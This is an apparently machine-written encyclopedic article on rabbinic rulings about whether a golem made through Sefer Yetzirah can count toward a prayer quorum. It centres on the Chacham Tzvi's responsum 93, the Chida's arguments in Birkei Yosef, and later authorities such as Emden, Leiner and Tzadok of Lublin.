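# The Chida on Counting a Golem for a Minyan, and Its Use in Jewish Law on AI

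## The Talmud's artificial man and the first rulings on counting one for prayer

Rabbi Chaim Yosef David Azulai, the eighteenth-century scholar known as the Chida, wrote *Birkei Yosef*, a commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law. In his comments on the quorum for communal prayer (Orach Chaim 55), he discusses an artificial human made by a holy man through mystical means, a creature that later writers call a golem. He says it cannot count as the tenth man when only nine have come to pray.

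Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Ashkenazi (1656–1718) asked whether a golem counts toward a minyan before the Chida did. The question appears in his *Chacham Tzvi*, a volume of responsa, the written answers that rabbis give to questions of Jewish law (halakha). Ashkenazi, who is also known as the Chacham Tzvi, drew on a story a few lines long in the Talmud. Writers on robots and artificial intelligence now cite these rulings often. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) mentions "countless discussions" that cite the Chacham Tzvi, and quotes his biographer, Yosie Levine, who thinks the responsum has become "required reading" for ethicists.

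### Who makes up the ten

In all of these sources a minyan means ten adult Jewish men. A man may pray alone, but he needs nine others to say a davar shebikedusha, a prayer of sanctification such as Kaddish or Kedusha. The rule rests on Leviticus 22:32, where God says "I shall be sanctified within the children of Israel." The Talmud (Berakhot 21b) derives the number ten by matching the word "within" to another verse, where the same word appears with a "congregation" of ten. The rest of the phrase requires the ten to be children of Israel, so a participant who is not one of them does not count, even if he knows the prayers well.

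Sefaria's *Ohr Zarua, Volume I.196*, a thirteenth-century code, takes up a Talmudic passage on borderline candidates for a quorum. Women, slaves and minors do not join the formal invitation to grace after meals, but Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi would still let a baby in its cradle or a slave complete a group of ten. Against him the Talmud brings the story of Rabbi Eliezer, who walked into a synagogue, found fewer than ten men, and freed his slave to make up the number. The story implies that the slave counted only once he was free, though the passage goes on to find a way around that inference. Freeing him changed his legal standing but not his mind or voice, and a rabbi would naturally ask about an artificial man's legal standing too.

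### Rava's man

The story comes from Sanhedrin 65b. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, remarks that the righteous could create a world if they wished, since according to Isaiah only sin separates people from God. The Talmud then reports that Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira spoke to the man and got no answer. He said that it must come from one of the "group", and told it to return to its dust. The Talmud next describes two other sages, Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya, who studied a book of creation every Sabbath eve and used it to make a calf, which they ate. Grossman (2024) points out in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* that a page or so later the Talmud classes their calf-making as permitted, unlike sorcery.

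Rava made the man, though retellings sometimes credit Rabbi Zeira, who only met it and unmade it. The story uses the Aramaic word *gavra*, "a man", rather than "golem". The translation in Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* adds "a golem" as an explanation. According to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, the story is twenty-three Aramaic words long and gives no reason for Rabbi Zeira's command. The meaning of "group" is also uncertain. Sefaria's translator takes it to mean the Sages, while the version in Sapir (2023) has Rabbi Zeira call the man a "creature of the magicians".

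The Talmud also does not explain how Rava made the man. The usual answer comes from Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, who says Rava combined letters of the divine name as the mystical Sefer Yetzirah ("Book of Formation") teaches. A kabbalistic work quoted in Olam Hahalachah's *אדם הנברא בספר יצירה* (2025) describes the procedure. The makers took soil that nobody had worked, spread it on the ground, engraved in it the name of the thing they wanted to make, and combined each letter of that name with the whole alphabet. Reversing the combinations erased the creature. On this account, Rabbi Zeira was reversing the letters as he spoke, not only giving an order.

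### Responsum 93

The Chacham Tzvi published his very short responsum in 1712. He opens by saying he was unsure whether a man made through Sefer Yetzirah counts toward the ten needed for Kaddish and Kedusha. His first example is Rava's man. His second comes from his own family, since people had testified that his ancestor Rabbi Elijah, head of the rabbinical court of Chelm in Poland, also made such a man.

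Many writers make Elijah his grandfather, because the Hebrew word he uses can mean either. On the Main Line's *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010) shows from the dates that this is most unlikely: Elijah died in 1583, by the blog's dating, and the Chacham Tzvi was not born until 1656. Nor does the responsum have anything to do with Prague, the setting of the golem legend most people know. Elijah was a real sixteenth-century rabbi who, as far as anyone knows, never set foot there, according to Leiman, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*

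The Chacham Tzvi's one-line argument against counting the creature is that the verse requires "the children of Israel", and the creature is not one of them.

The Chacham Tzvi's argument for counting an artificial man starts from a Talmudic passage about raising children. The second book of Samuel mentions five children of Michal, King Saul's daughter, but the Talmud (Sanhedrin 19b) holds that her sister Merav bore them and Michal only raised them. It concludes that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as if they had given birth to the child. The Chacham Tzvi reasons that if raising a child can amount to bearing it, perhaps making one can too. Rava's man was the handiwork of a righteous person, and the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so the creature might belong to the children of Israel.

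Grossman suggests that the line about handiwork goes back to Rashi's comment on Noah, where the "offspring" of the righteous are their good deeds. The Chacham Tzvi tentatively treats this figure of speech as a rule of descent. His argument from raising orphans also has a gap. Merav's sons were already Israelites when Michal took them in, so the passage shows how a child might acquire a second parent, but not how something outside the Jewish people might join it. Grossman compares a later proposal by Rabbi Shlomo Kluger that raising an orphan might fulfil the commandment to have children, though Kluger admitted that an orphan is not the same as an actual child.

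The Chacham Tzvi does not try to settle the matter by weighing the verse against the analogy. He goes back to the story and argues from what Rabbi Zeira did:

1. Rabbi Zeira told the creature to return to its dust, and so killed it.
2. This was not murder, because the creature had not formed inside a woman.
3. Even so, he should not have removed it from the world if it had a use.
4. A creature able to complete a minyan would have had a use.
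5. Therefore it could not complete a minyan.

The second step rests on Genesis 9:6. Translators usually take the verse to say that if someone sheds human blood, "by a human" shall his own blood be shed. But the Hebrew word *ba'adam* can also mean "in a human", and if it belongs to the first half of the sentence, the verse forbids shedding the blood of a human within a human. The Talmud uses this reading elsewhere (Sanhedrin 57b) to cover the killing of a fetus. The Chacham Tzvi uses it to limit the prohibition to killing someone who formed in a mother's womb, though he concedes that the verse has other interpretations. Grossman reports that two later rabbis, Gershon Leiner and Asher Weiss, found no sign of such an exemption in the Talmud, the Midrash or the medieval authorities.

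The Chacham Tzvi still needs the step establishing that the killing was lawful, because without it a reader would ask how Rabbi Zeira could kill a man. (A commenter at On the Main Line suggested another answer, which the Chacham Tzvi never considers, that perhaps Rabbi Zeira was a murderer.) But once the killing is lawful, the proof depends entirely on the third step, which is weak. It assumes that Rabbi Zeira was thinking about the needs of a prayer quorum, and that nothing else about the creature gave him a good reason to destroy it. The Chida agreed with the ruling but objected to this proof.

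### Not a Jew, or not a human?

Even if Rabbi Zeira's behaviour shows that the creature could not be counted in a minyan, it does not show why. Grossman asks whether the creature is excluded because it is not Jewish or because it is not even human.

Olam Hahalachah takes the first view, arguing that the Chacham Tzvi must have assumed the creature was human, or he would never have considered counting a piece of flesh toward ten. This argument has some force. The only consideration he raises against the creature is the phrase "children of Israel". He also looked for a verse to exclude it from the law of murder, which would have been unnecessary if he thought it was plainly not human. He could have thought so, because Rabbi Isaiah Horowitz, a leading authority of the previous century, had held that people and animals made through Sefer Yetzirah do not have the legal status of real ones. But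 all of this is evidence about how the Chacham Tzvi framed his question, and his answer would hold even if the creature were an animal in human shape.

Modern summaries tend to attribute claims to the Chacham Tzvi that are not in the printed text of his responsum. Jewish Journal's account says he concluded that the creature had never been fully human because Rabbi Zeira was not considered a murderer, and Levine sums up the golem of the responsum as "little more than a soulless brute". The Chacham Tzvi treats the lawfulness of the killing as a difficulty to resolve before he can argue from usefulness, and he does not mention souls.

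### Did he change his mind?

The Chacham Tzvi does mention souls in a later note, which has led to a story that he retracted his view. Spitz (2017), in *Of Elul, L'David, and Golems*, says that he was at first undecided, and that a text published after his death shows him reversing himself and ruling strictly. The Mishnah Berurah, the standard modern commentary on this part of the code, also leaves the matter in doubt, in line with Spitz's first point.

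The responsum does not support this. It opens in doubt, but after setting out the two sides, the Chacham Tzvi writes "it seems to me", gives his proof, and concludes, before signing his name, that "surely" the creature does not join the ten for any davar shebikedusha. "It seems to me" is an ordinary way for a rabbi to deliver a decision, though it may sound like hedging in English. Olam Hahalachah also reads the text as a question that the Chacham Tzvi raised and then resolved. He had ruled against counting the creature from the start, so he had no lenient ruling to retract.

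In the later note, the Chacham Tzvi supports the same conclusion on different grounds. According to Grossman, he cites Rabbi Moshe Cordovero, the sixteenth-century kabbalist, and argues that Cordovero's view of Rava's man supports his own ruling. Another of the Chacham Tzvi's sons, Rabbi Meshulam Ashkenazi, printed the note among his own responsa.

Kabbalists distinguish several levels of soul, including *nefesh*, *ruach* and *neshamah*, the highest of the three. Cordovero thought it preposterous that a person could bring any of them down from above into a newly made body, even by the power of the letters. He concluded that Rava's man had "neither neshamah nor nefesh nor ruah, but mere life", at about the level of an animal. Cordovero meant this as a claim about the limits of human power, with no bearing on prayer. If the Chacham Tzvi changed his mind about anything, it was probably about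 whether the creature fell short as a Jew or as a human being. His responsum left that question open, but in the note, where he borrows Cordovero's claim, he leans heavily toward the second answer.

### Emden and the trained dog

In the Talmud's story, Rabbi Zeira spoke to the man and it did not reply. Most readers notice this silence first, but it plays no part in responsum 93, where the Chacham Tzvi quotes only the words that destroyed the man. Others had already treated the silence as important. Rabbi Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator of the generation after Cordovero, identified speech with the neshamah. In his view, Rava could not create that power, so his man had only the kind of life that an animal also has.

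The Chacham Tzvi's son, Rabbi Jacob Emden (died 1776), agreed with his father that the creature does not count, but gave a new reason. In his collection *She'elat Ya'avetz* (2:82), he writes that "this man had no intelligence at all" (Grossman's translation), and his evidence is that it did not answer when Rabbi Zeira spoke to it.

He anticipates an objection based on the law of the cheresh, whom classical halakha treats as lacking legal competence and does not count toward a minyan. In the Talmudic passages gathered in Sefaria's *חרש*, a cheresh is someone who neither hears nor speaks, while a person who hears but cannot speak is fully competent. (Since the nineteenth century, authorities have argued over whether the old presumption still fits deaf people, given modern education.) Rava sent his man to Rabbi Zeira and it went, so it seems to have heard him. If it could hear and was merely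 mute, the law ought to treat it as competent, and its silence would prove nothing about its mind.

Emden replies that the creature could not hear, since if it could, it would also have been able to speak. It found its way to Rabbi Zeira because it understood gestures, as a dog does when trained to run errands and carry things to and from people. Emden credits the cheresh with at least a weak intelligence, which places the creature below him, so if the cheresh does not complete a minyan, the creature certainly does not.

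The dog comparison explains well how something could carry out an errand without understanding words, and it is compatible with the Talmud, which never mentions how Rava gave the instruction. The premise about hearing is weaker. The law that Emden is answering already recognises people who hear but do not speak, so he needs a further reason to think that Rava's man was incapable of speech and not just mute as they are. His only evidence is one conversation in which it failed to answer. His argument is also narrower than Cordovero's, because Cordovero's denial covers anything a human being could make, whereas Emden's argument alone would not apply to a creature that understood Rabbi Zeira and replied.

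In the same responsum Emden adds, as an aside, a story he had heard from his father about the golem of Chelm. Elijah saw the creature growing and became afraid that it would destroy the world. He pulled out the divine name fixed in its forehead, and it fell back into dust, but it injured him as he worked the name loose and left a scar on his face. The story does not appear in responsum 93, where the Chacham Tzvi mentions Elijah only as a second example. It also fits poorly with the Chacham Tzvi's proof, because by the family's own account Elijah destroyed a golem out of fear, without asking whether it might be useful for prayers. The Chida later suggested that Rabbi Zeira may have had the same fear.

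## What the Chida wrote in Birkei Yosef

The Chida, Azulai (1724–1806), came from Jerusalem and spent much of his life travelling around Europe to raise money for the Jewish communities in the land of Israel, especially Hebron. According to a biography on Sefaria, he visited famous libraries wherever he went and examined their books and manuscripts. The National Library of Israel's catalogue records that Giovanni Vincenzo Falorni printed *Birkei Yosef* in Livorno, Italy, between 1774 and 1776, starting with the volume on Orach Chaim. The title page lists new rulings of the Chida's own and others taken from the manuscripts of great scholars, and the golem passage includes some of both.

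The passage begins with "a man formed through Sefer Yetzirah" and reports the ruling of Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, the Chacham Tzvi, in responsum 93. The Chida introduces the ruling with the verb *he'elah*, which rabbinic writers use when someone has discussed a question and reached a conclusion. So the Chida, writing about sixty years after the responsum appeared, read it as deciding that the creature does not count toward a minyan. The Mishnah Berurah later read it as leaving the matter in doubt.

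### Rabbi Eliezer's slave

The Chida next mentions seeing a letter by Rabbi Leib Katz, son of the author of *Sha'ar Efraim*, a collection of responsa. (The Hebrew gives only the initial of Katz's other name. Spitz expands it to Yosef, though Leib is more usually paired with Yehuda.) Katz thought he could prove the Chacham Tzvi's ruling from another story, in which Rabbi Eliezer freed his slave to make up a quorum.

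The Talmud (Gittin 38b) objects to that story because it reads Leviticus 25:46, which speaks of keeping such slaves in service forever, as a positive commandment that an owner breaks by freeing his slave. It answers that Rabbi Eliezer needed a tenth man for another commandment, which took priority. Katz asks why he had to break any commandment at all. The Midrash HaNe'elam, a part of the Zohar, describes Rabbi Eliezer as a man of great mystical power, so he could have made a man through Sefer Yetzirah and kept his slave. Since he did not, Katz concludes that a man made this way would not have counted as the tenth.

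Katz's reasoning is much like the Chacham Tzvi's. The Chacham Tzvi had argued that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a creature that could complete a minyan, and Katz argues that Rabbi Eliezer would have made one. Each proof depends on knowing why a sage in a very short story acted as he did, and fails if he could have had another reason.

The Chida suggests other reasons. Olam Hahalachah, which reproduces this part of the passage, lists three objections. The first is that Rabbi Eliezer may have known how to make a man but refrained out of piety. This is the least convincing, because it means he was too scrupulous to make a golem but willing to set aside a commandment of the Torah. The Talmud does excuse him for freeing the slave, but Katz asked why he should have needed the excuse.

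The second objection is better. The Chida says that making a golem may need a great deal of preparation, so even an adept could not do it whenever he liked. Rabbi Eliezer was already in the synagogue when he found he was one man short of a minyan. Freeing a slave was much quicker than the kabbalists' procedure with soil and letter combinations, which would have kept the congregation waiting.

In his third objection the Chida denies that Rabbi Eliezer broke a commandment. He relies on Rabbi Nissim of Gerona, the fourteenth-century Talmudist known as the Ran, who thought the Torah's ban on freeing slaves was meant only to stop owners from giving them freedom as a gift. An owner who frees a slave to fulfil a commandment is serving his own need, so the Ran compares the case to one where the slave has paid for himself. Karo cites this explanation in another of his works. If the Ran is right, Rabbi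 Eliezer had two permitted ways of finding a tenth man, and his choice to free a slave is no evidence against counting a golem. He still lost a slave, but Katz's argument was about the sin, not the expense.

Olam Hahalachah adds two difficulties, both about timing. Rabbi Asher ben Yehiel, the medieval authority known as the Rosh, says that Rabbi Eliezer needed the quorum for the annual reading about Amalek, which takes place on a Sabbath. Making a man might count as building, which is forbidden on the Sabbath, since Genesis says that God "built" the rib into a woman. Rabbi Solomon ibn Adret, the Rashba, also held that Sefer Yetzirah could produce people and animals only on a Friday, the day God first created them. He inferred this from the two sages who made a calf every Sabbath eve but not at the four times of year when demand for meat was highest. If either objection holds, Rabbi Eliezer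 could not have made his tenth man that day, whether or not such a man would count toward the quorum.

This proof was Katz's, and the words quoted in Olam Hahalachah show that the Chida repeated it in order to answer it. Olam Hahalachah nevertheless introduces it as a proof that the Chida and Rabbi Efraim Zalman Margaliot brought in support of the Chacham Tzvi, and only afterwards explains that the Chida rejected it. The Chida still accepted the ruling. Spitz lists him among the authorities who say that a golem does not count, and notes that he disagreed with Katz's proofs.

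### Even if the creature is human

The Chida then returns to his subject with the words *u-le-mai de-asa'an alah*, roughly "as for the matter we came to discuss". Grossman cites this part of the passage for a new argument that even if Rava's man was human, he could not speak and so had the status of a cheresh, who does not count toward a minyan.

This argument takes one detail from the Talmud's story, the creature's failure to answer, and applies a rule about human beings already in the Shulchan Aruch, so it does not depend on guessing what a sage was thinking. It also makes the dispute over descent unnecessary. Even if the Chacham Tzvi's analogy with raising an orphan succeeds, and the handiwork of the righteous really is their offspring, the creature would be the child of a Jew, and many children of Jews do not count toward a minyan, for instance because they are under age.

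The rule is in the same chapter, at Orach Chaim 55:8. Someone who can speak but not hear, or hear but not speak, is treated as a competent adult and counts toward the ten. Someone who can neither hear nor speak is treated as a minor or a *shoteh*, someone the law regards as lacking sanity, and does not count.

One Talmudic passage in Sefaria's collection on the cheresh lists deaf women among those who need others to examine them for ritual purity. The Talmud objects that a deaf woman could examine herself. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch remembered one in his neighbourhood who did so, and she was so good at it that her friends brought their own cases to her. The Talmud replies that this woman could speak and so was not a cheresh in the usual sense, and it accepts that she was competent.

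### A mute man who hears

Grossman's summary of the Chida mentions only that Rava's man could not speak. Under 55:8, a man who can hear but cannot speak still counts toward a minyan, so the Chida's conclusion follows only if Rava's man was also deaf.

The story does not establish whether the golem could hear. Rabbi Zeira spoke to him and got no reply. The golem may have been deaf, or he may have heard and been unable to answer. If he could hear, he would be among the mute people who count toward the ten under the code.

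Rava sent his man on an errand, which suggests that the man could hear. Emden had answered this difficulty by comparing him to a trained dog that follows gestures. The Chida can appeal to gestures without comparing the man to a dog. The Mishnah allows a cheresh to marry and divorce by gestures, which implies that he can understand signs well enough to do something with serious consequences. A deaf and mute man could therefore have carried out Rava's errand. The errand is compatible with the Chida's classification of the creature as a cheresh and does not show that it was anything less. But it does not prove the classification, because the Chida still needs the premise that Rava's man was deaf. The only evidence for that is his silence, and a mute man who could hear would also have been silent.

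Yehuda Sahala, a rabbi in Tel Aviv, explains the reason for excluding a cheresh in *התמורות ההלכתיות ביחס לחרשים* (2024), an article on how halakha's treatment of deaf people has changed. He writes that the Sages assumed a person cut off from communication could not understand the meaning of what was happening around him. They therefore grouped the cheresh with the minor and the shoteh and exempted him from all the commandments. In recent generations, special schools have taught deaf people to communicate, so rabbis have had to ask whether the law changes when that assumption no longer holds.

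Authorities disagree about whether a deaf person who has learned to communicate in writing and understands what he is doing is still a cheresh. Rabbi Shmuel David sets out four opinions in *החרש אילם בימינו*, an article in the journal *Tzohar*. Some authorities say that a person born deaf remains a cheresh even then, and others are unsure whether he does. A third opinion is that anyone competent in worldly affairs is not a cheresh, even if he does not speak. The fourth is that a deaf person must speak at least a little to be outside the category.

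These opinions would lead to different rulings on an artificial man who was intelligent but silent. If understanding is enough to keep someone from being a cheresh, he could prove his understanding in writing, and the Chida's argument would no longer exclude him. If the law requires some speech, he would remain a cheresh however well he wrote. The Chida published *Birkei Yosef* before the nineteenth-century debate began, and Rava's man gave no sign of understanding Rabbi Zeira. The Chida therefore didn't have to choose between speech and understanding, and his argument doesn't show that he thought speech makes someone a person.

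### Why Rabbi Zeira may have destroyed it

The Chida returned to Rava's man in *Mar'it ha-Ayin*, a commentary on the narrative parts of the Talmud that was among the last books he printed. There, according to Grossman, he suggests that Rabbi Zeira may have destroyed the creature because it was dangerous.

This removes the third step of the Chacham Tzvi's proof, the claim that Rabbi Zeira should not have destroyed the creature if it had a use. If Rabbi Zeira thought it might hurt somebody, he could have returned it to dust even though he knew it could complete a minyan.

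The suggestion that Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man because he was dangerous is a guess. The Talmud gives no hint of danger, and in the story the man only arrives and stays silent. The fear of such creatures appears in Emden's account of the golem of Chelm, and Grossman finds it in Jewish writers only from about the eighteenth century. The suggestion is still a good objection, because the Chacham Tzvi needed to show that uselessness was the only plausible reason for destroying the creature, and he gave no argument against the alternatives.

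The story does not specify how dangerous the creature was or whether anyone nearby was short of a tenth man. A defender of the Chacham Tzvi would need to know both to reply that Rabbi Zeira could have kept it under watch, or used it for one service before getting rid of it.

The danger explanation also covers only part of the responsum. It explains why Rabbi Zeira was willing to give up something useful, but the Chacham Tzvi separately argued that the killing was not murder because the creature had not formed inside a woman. A threat can sometimes justify killing a human being, but a vague fear of what someone may do later is not normally enough. If the Chida thought that Rava's man was fully human, he would still have needed the Chacham Tzvi's exemption, or something like it, to defend Rabbi Zeira.

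With both proofs in doubt, the cheresh argument is the only positive reason of the Chida's own that Grossman reports for the ruling. The order of printing suggests that the Chida did not devise it to fill the gap left by the danger explanation, because *Birkei Yosef* was printed before that explanation.

### The Chida's other references to golems

The Chida returned to the minyan question in *Machazik Berakhah*, a later set of notes on the Shulchan Aruch, at the same point in the code. He also discussed golems in *Tzavarei Shalal*, in his comments on the weekly portion Va'etchanan, and in *Midbar Kedemot*, an alphabetical work on religious topics, under the letter yud. Spitz cites all three passages for the same ruling, that a golem does not count toward a minyan, so there is no sign that the Chida ever changed his mind.

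Spitz adds that in *Mar'it ha-Ayin* the Chida quotes *Chesed le-Avraham*, a book by his ancestor Rabbi Avraham Azulai, who also wrote an important commentary on the Zohar. According to Sefaria's biography, the Chida was Azulai's great-great-grandson. Olam Hahalachah cites *Chesed le-Avraham* for a midrash about the meal that Abraham served to his three visitors. Genesis 18:8 mentions the calf "which he had made", which most readers take to mean that he had cooked it. The midrash takes the verb literally and says that Abraham had created the calf through Sefer Yetzirah. This has no bearing on who can join a quorum, but it gives some idea of the tradition in which the Chida grew up, since his own family's books treated Sefer Yetzirah as something that people had really used to make living things.

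The Chida also vouched for a more recent case in *Shem ha-Gedolim*, his dictionary of rabbis and their books. Spitz says that in its entry on Elijah of Chelm, the Chida attests that Elijah's golem existed. The Chida was an unusually well-read bibliographer, and his opinion on whether a manuscript was genuine would carry weight, but he was born about 140 years after Elijah died. By his time the Chacham Tzvi had already printed the family's report, so the entry shows what the Chida believed and should not count as separate evidence that Elijah made anything.

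The Chida's belief that a man could be artificially made helps to explain how he answered Katz. A sceptic could have replied that Rabbi Eliezer did not make a man because nobody can. The Chida instead grants that Rabbi Eliezer had the knowledge, and asks whether he had the time and whether he would have thought it right. He treats the status of an artificial man as an unusual question of practical law, not a thought experiment.

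### Three grounds for exclusion

There are three different reasons that someone might give for leaving Rava's man out of a minyan, and writers who cite "the golem ruling" often run them together:

- **He is not a Jew.** The verse speaks of "the children of Israel", and nobody in Israel gave birth to him. The Chacham Tzvi raised this consideration in his responsum.
- **He is not a human being.** He has only the kind of life that an animal has, as Cordovero thought, and the Chacham Tzvi adopted this view in his later note.
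- **He is a human being without legal competence.** He neither hears nor speaks, so he has the same status as a cheresh.

The Chida relies on the third. He argues that even if the creature is human, it still does not count toward a minyan. Strictly speaking, he has to suppose that it is also Jewish, because a non-Jewish human does not count in any case, and the argument from competence would then make no difference. He therefore has to grant, for the sake of argument, everything that the Chacham Tzvi's analogy with the orphan was meant to establish.

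The Chida grants this only for the sake of argument, so it does not show that he thought Rava's man was human, much less a Jew. It also does not show that he agreed with Cordovero that the creature was an animal, since he would then have had no need to ask whether it was deaf. In a separate note, Spitz cites several authorities for the view that a golem is an animal in human form because it cannot speak. He does not include the Chida among them, although the Chida also argued from the golem's silence.

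The third ground also has much narrower consequences than the second. A Jewish cheresh does not complete a quorum, but he is a Jew and a human being, he can marry, and killing him is murder. A creature with animal life has none of that standing. So even if Rava's man was a cheresh, as the Chida argued, that would not determine whether Rabbi Zeira was free to destroy him. And if a man made in the same way had heard Rabbi Zeira's question and answered it sensibly, the cheresh argument would not have kept him out of the minyan. Excluding him would have required showing that he was not a Jew or not a human being, and the cheresh argument does not settle either question.

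## How later authorities answered and used the discussion

Rabbis continued to discuss whether a golem could count toward a minyan through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, often in marginal notes or in books on other subjects. Most concluded that it could not, but they disagreed about what it lacked, and therefore about whether a better golem could ever count.

### Does a golem have to turn thirteen?

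*Likutei Chaver ben Chaim*, a nineteenth-century collection of notes, contains an answer to one of the Chida's arguments. According to Spitz, its author says that even a golem would have to be thirteen years old, counting from the day of its creation, before it could join a minyan. Thirteen is the age at which a Jewish boy comes of age, and on this view the same requirement applies to a golem even if it was created full-grown.

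Spitz does not specify which of the Chida's arguments this answers. It does little to answer the cheresh argument, since a man who neither hears nor speaks does not count at any age. It is more useful against the proofs from stories. Rabbi Leib Katz had asked why Rabbi Eliezer freed his slave when he could have created a golem to serve as the tenth man. If a new golem is a minor, creating one would have left the congregation one short. The Chida had already rejected Katz's proof for other reasons, and this would have given him another. The age rule also weakens the Chacham Tzvi's proof. Rava's man was presumably new, so he could not yet have counted as a tenth man when Rabbi Zeira destroyed him, though he might have counted thirteen years later.

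Rabbi Menashe Klein, a prolific twentieth-century writer of responsa, rejected the age rule. He replied that a birthday changes the status of an actual Jew because he gains intelligence as he grows older. Since a golem does not gain intelligence with age, turning thirteen would not change its status.

Klein's reply treats age as a stand-in for understanding, which sensibly explains why the law makes children wait. But it assumes that a golem cannot learn, and the Talmud gives little support for that. The Talmud describes only one meeting, in which the man Rava made failed to answer one person. Emden says the golem of Chelm grew, but the reports mention only growth in size. If a golem did learn from experience, Klein's reason for ignoring its age would no longer apply, and he would need another reason to exclude it.

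### Joseph's nine brothers

Rabbi Baruch Frankel-Teomim, known as the Barukh Ta'am after one of his books, tried to support the Chacham Tzvi with another story about a missing tenth man. He wrote it in the margin of the Chacham Tzvi's responsa, and Olam Hahalachah quotes it from a later book by Rabbi Moshe Menachem Walden.

The Barukh Ta'am concludes from a midrash that a golem cannot complete a quorum of ten. In the midrash, Joseph's brothers sell him and want to pronounce a ban on anyone who tells their father. The ban requires ten people, but Reuben and Benjamin are away, so the nine remaining brothers include God as the tenth. Rabbi Isaiah Horowitz had written that the brothers knew how to use Sefer Yetzirah, and the Barukh Ta'am reasons that they would have made a man if he could have counted as the tenth.

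This is Katz's argument applied to different people, and most of the same answers apply. Making a man might have taken too long, as the Chida said about Rabbi Eliezer. *Olam Hahalachah* answers with the Rashba's opinion that *Sefer Yetzirah* produces people and animals only on a Friday, and the brothers may have met on another day. If *Likutei Chaver ben Chaim* is right about age, a newly made man would not have helped them.

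The proof also depends on Horowitz's defense of the brothers against Joseph's accusations that they ate limbs torn from living animals and were suspect in sexual matters. Horowitz suggested that they had made the animal, and perhaps a woman, through Sefer Yetzirah, and that the laws about real animals and real women did not apply to such creatures. Rabbi Moses Sofer, the leading Hungarian authority of the early nineteenth century, could accept the calf but refused to believe the part about the woman. Anyone who accepts Horowitz's whole explanation already thinks that a made man is not legally a man, so he can exclude it from the ten without relying on what the brothers did.

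### The sleeper and the soul

Rabbi Yehuda Assad, a nineteenth-century Hungarian authority, looked for an answer in an existing dispute over whether a man who falls asleep during prayers counts toward the ten. The Shulchan Aruch (Orach Chaim 55:6) and the *Magen Avraham*, a standard commentary on it, count him. Two other commentaries, the *Taz* and the *Pri Chadash*, do not.

In his responsa *Yehudah Ya'aleh* (1:26), Assad explains the stricter opinion, that a sleeping man does not count toward a minyan, on the grounds that the neshamah (soul) departs during sleep. He reasons that if a man does not count while his soul is temporarily away, a golem, which never had one, certainly does not. Assad infers that the Chacham Tzvi agreed with the Shulchan Aruch that a sleeping man counts, because otherwise he would have had no reason to doubt whether a golem does.

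If a sleeper is excluded, so is a golem, but counting a sleeper would not show that a golem counts, because the sleeper may count as a Jewish adult who will soon wake up. Assad's inference about the Chacham Tzvi also assumes that the Chacham Tzvi thought the creature had no soul when he raised the question. The Chacham Tzvi's responsum does not mention souls, and Olam Hahalachah reads another part of Assad's responsum as attributing to him the view that such a man does have a neshamah. However, the Chacham Tzvi's later note supports Assad's assumption, since it adopts Cordovero's view that the creature has no neshamah.

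### Leiner's perfect man

Rabbi Gershon Chanoch Henoch Leiner, the nineteenth-century Hasidic rebbe of Radzyn, asked in *Sidrei Taharot* whether the corpse of a man made through Sefer Yetzirah would make people and objects ritually impure, as a human corpse does in Jewish law.

Leiner's answer depends on who made the man. Grossman explains that Leiner took literally Rava's remark about the righteous creating a world, and thought an artificial man would be as human as his maker was righteous. The Talmud lists four people who never sinned and died only because the serpent in Eden had brought death on everyone. In Leiner's view, someone that righteous could have made "a perfect, genuine man". Rava was great but not that righteous, so his man was incomplete. Rabbi Zeira recognised this when the creature did not speak, and he was free to destroy it because it was "merely as a beast in human form".

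Leiner has to explain why a human being who cannot speak is not also a beast. He says that an ordinary deaf-mute has the capacity for speech but something prevents him from using it or, in the Talmud's phrase for such a person, "his mouth hurts him". Rava's man lacked the capacity itself. This is a better reply than Emden's claim that anyone who can hear must be able to speak, because it allows for people who hear but do not talk. But the two kinds of silence look the same to an observer, so Rabbi Zeira could tell them apart only if he already knew, or guessed, that somebody had made the man.

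Leiner concludes that the law would treat a fully sentient artificial man as human "for all matters". His corpse would convey impurity, and he would count toward a minyan. But a minyan needs Jews, and full sentience would not make him Jewish. To establish that he is Jewish, Leiner accepts the Chacham Tzvi's argument from raising an orphan.

In Leiner's system the two requirements are always met together, because only a perfectly righteous person can make a complete man. Leiner therefore did not need to consider a complete man made by an ordinary person. Such a man would be sentient, but the argument that he is an Israelite would be harder to apply, because it relies on his maker's righteousness.

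Spitz includes Leiner's *Sidrei Taharot* in his long list of works that exclude a golem from a minyan. Leiner does exclude Rava's man, but the listing is misleading about golems in general, because he is the clearest example among these authorities of someone who would count an artificial man.

### Intelligent but not commanded

Rabbi Tzadok HaKohen of Lublin, another nineteenth-century Hasidic master, discussed Rava's man in a journal of ideas that had come to him in dreams. Spitz reports that Rabbi Tzadok supported Emden's ruling against counting a golem but disagreed with much of his reasoning, including the claim about hearing and speech.

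Emden had ranked Rava's man below a cheresh, and the Chida had argued that even a human golem would have the status of a cheresh. Tzadok ranks Rava's man higher. He explains that the law associates deafness with a lack of intelligence because a person born deaf has no chance to develop normally, and a person who becomes deaf later has suffered some defect in the brain. Neither reason applies to someone made as an adult, so Rava's man may have been fully intelligent even though he could neither hear nor speak.

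Tzadok's argument is the most direct challenge to the Chida's in the later literature, although Grossman does not present it as a reply to the Chida. The Chida took a rule about deaf and mute people and applied it to a creature with the same outward signs. Tzadok examines the reasons for the rule and finds that they do not apply to the creature. His argument removes the grounds for presuming that Rava's man understood nothing, though it does not prove that he understood anything.

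Tzadok still does not think the creature is a Jew. He places it with non-Jewish humans, who in his view lack the divine part of the soul that Jews have. Since non-Jews talk, he has to explain why the creature did not. He says their talk is not true speech and comes from the forces of impurity, and that a man made through holy letters could have no connection with those forces. This explanation rests on a mystical doctrine about Jewish and non-Jewish souls, so it has little force for anyone who does not hold that doctrine.

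Tzadok then adds an argument meant to hold even if the Chacham Tzvi was right that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, which would make the creature a Jew. The commandments begin with phrases such as "Speak to the children of Israel", and Tzadok says they do not address an artificial man. In his view, such a man has no living soul and no afterlife in which to receive reward or punishment, so he is not obligated in the commandments and cannot complete a quorum.

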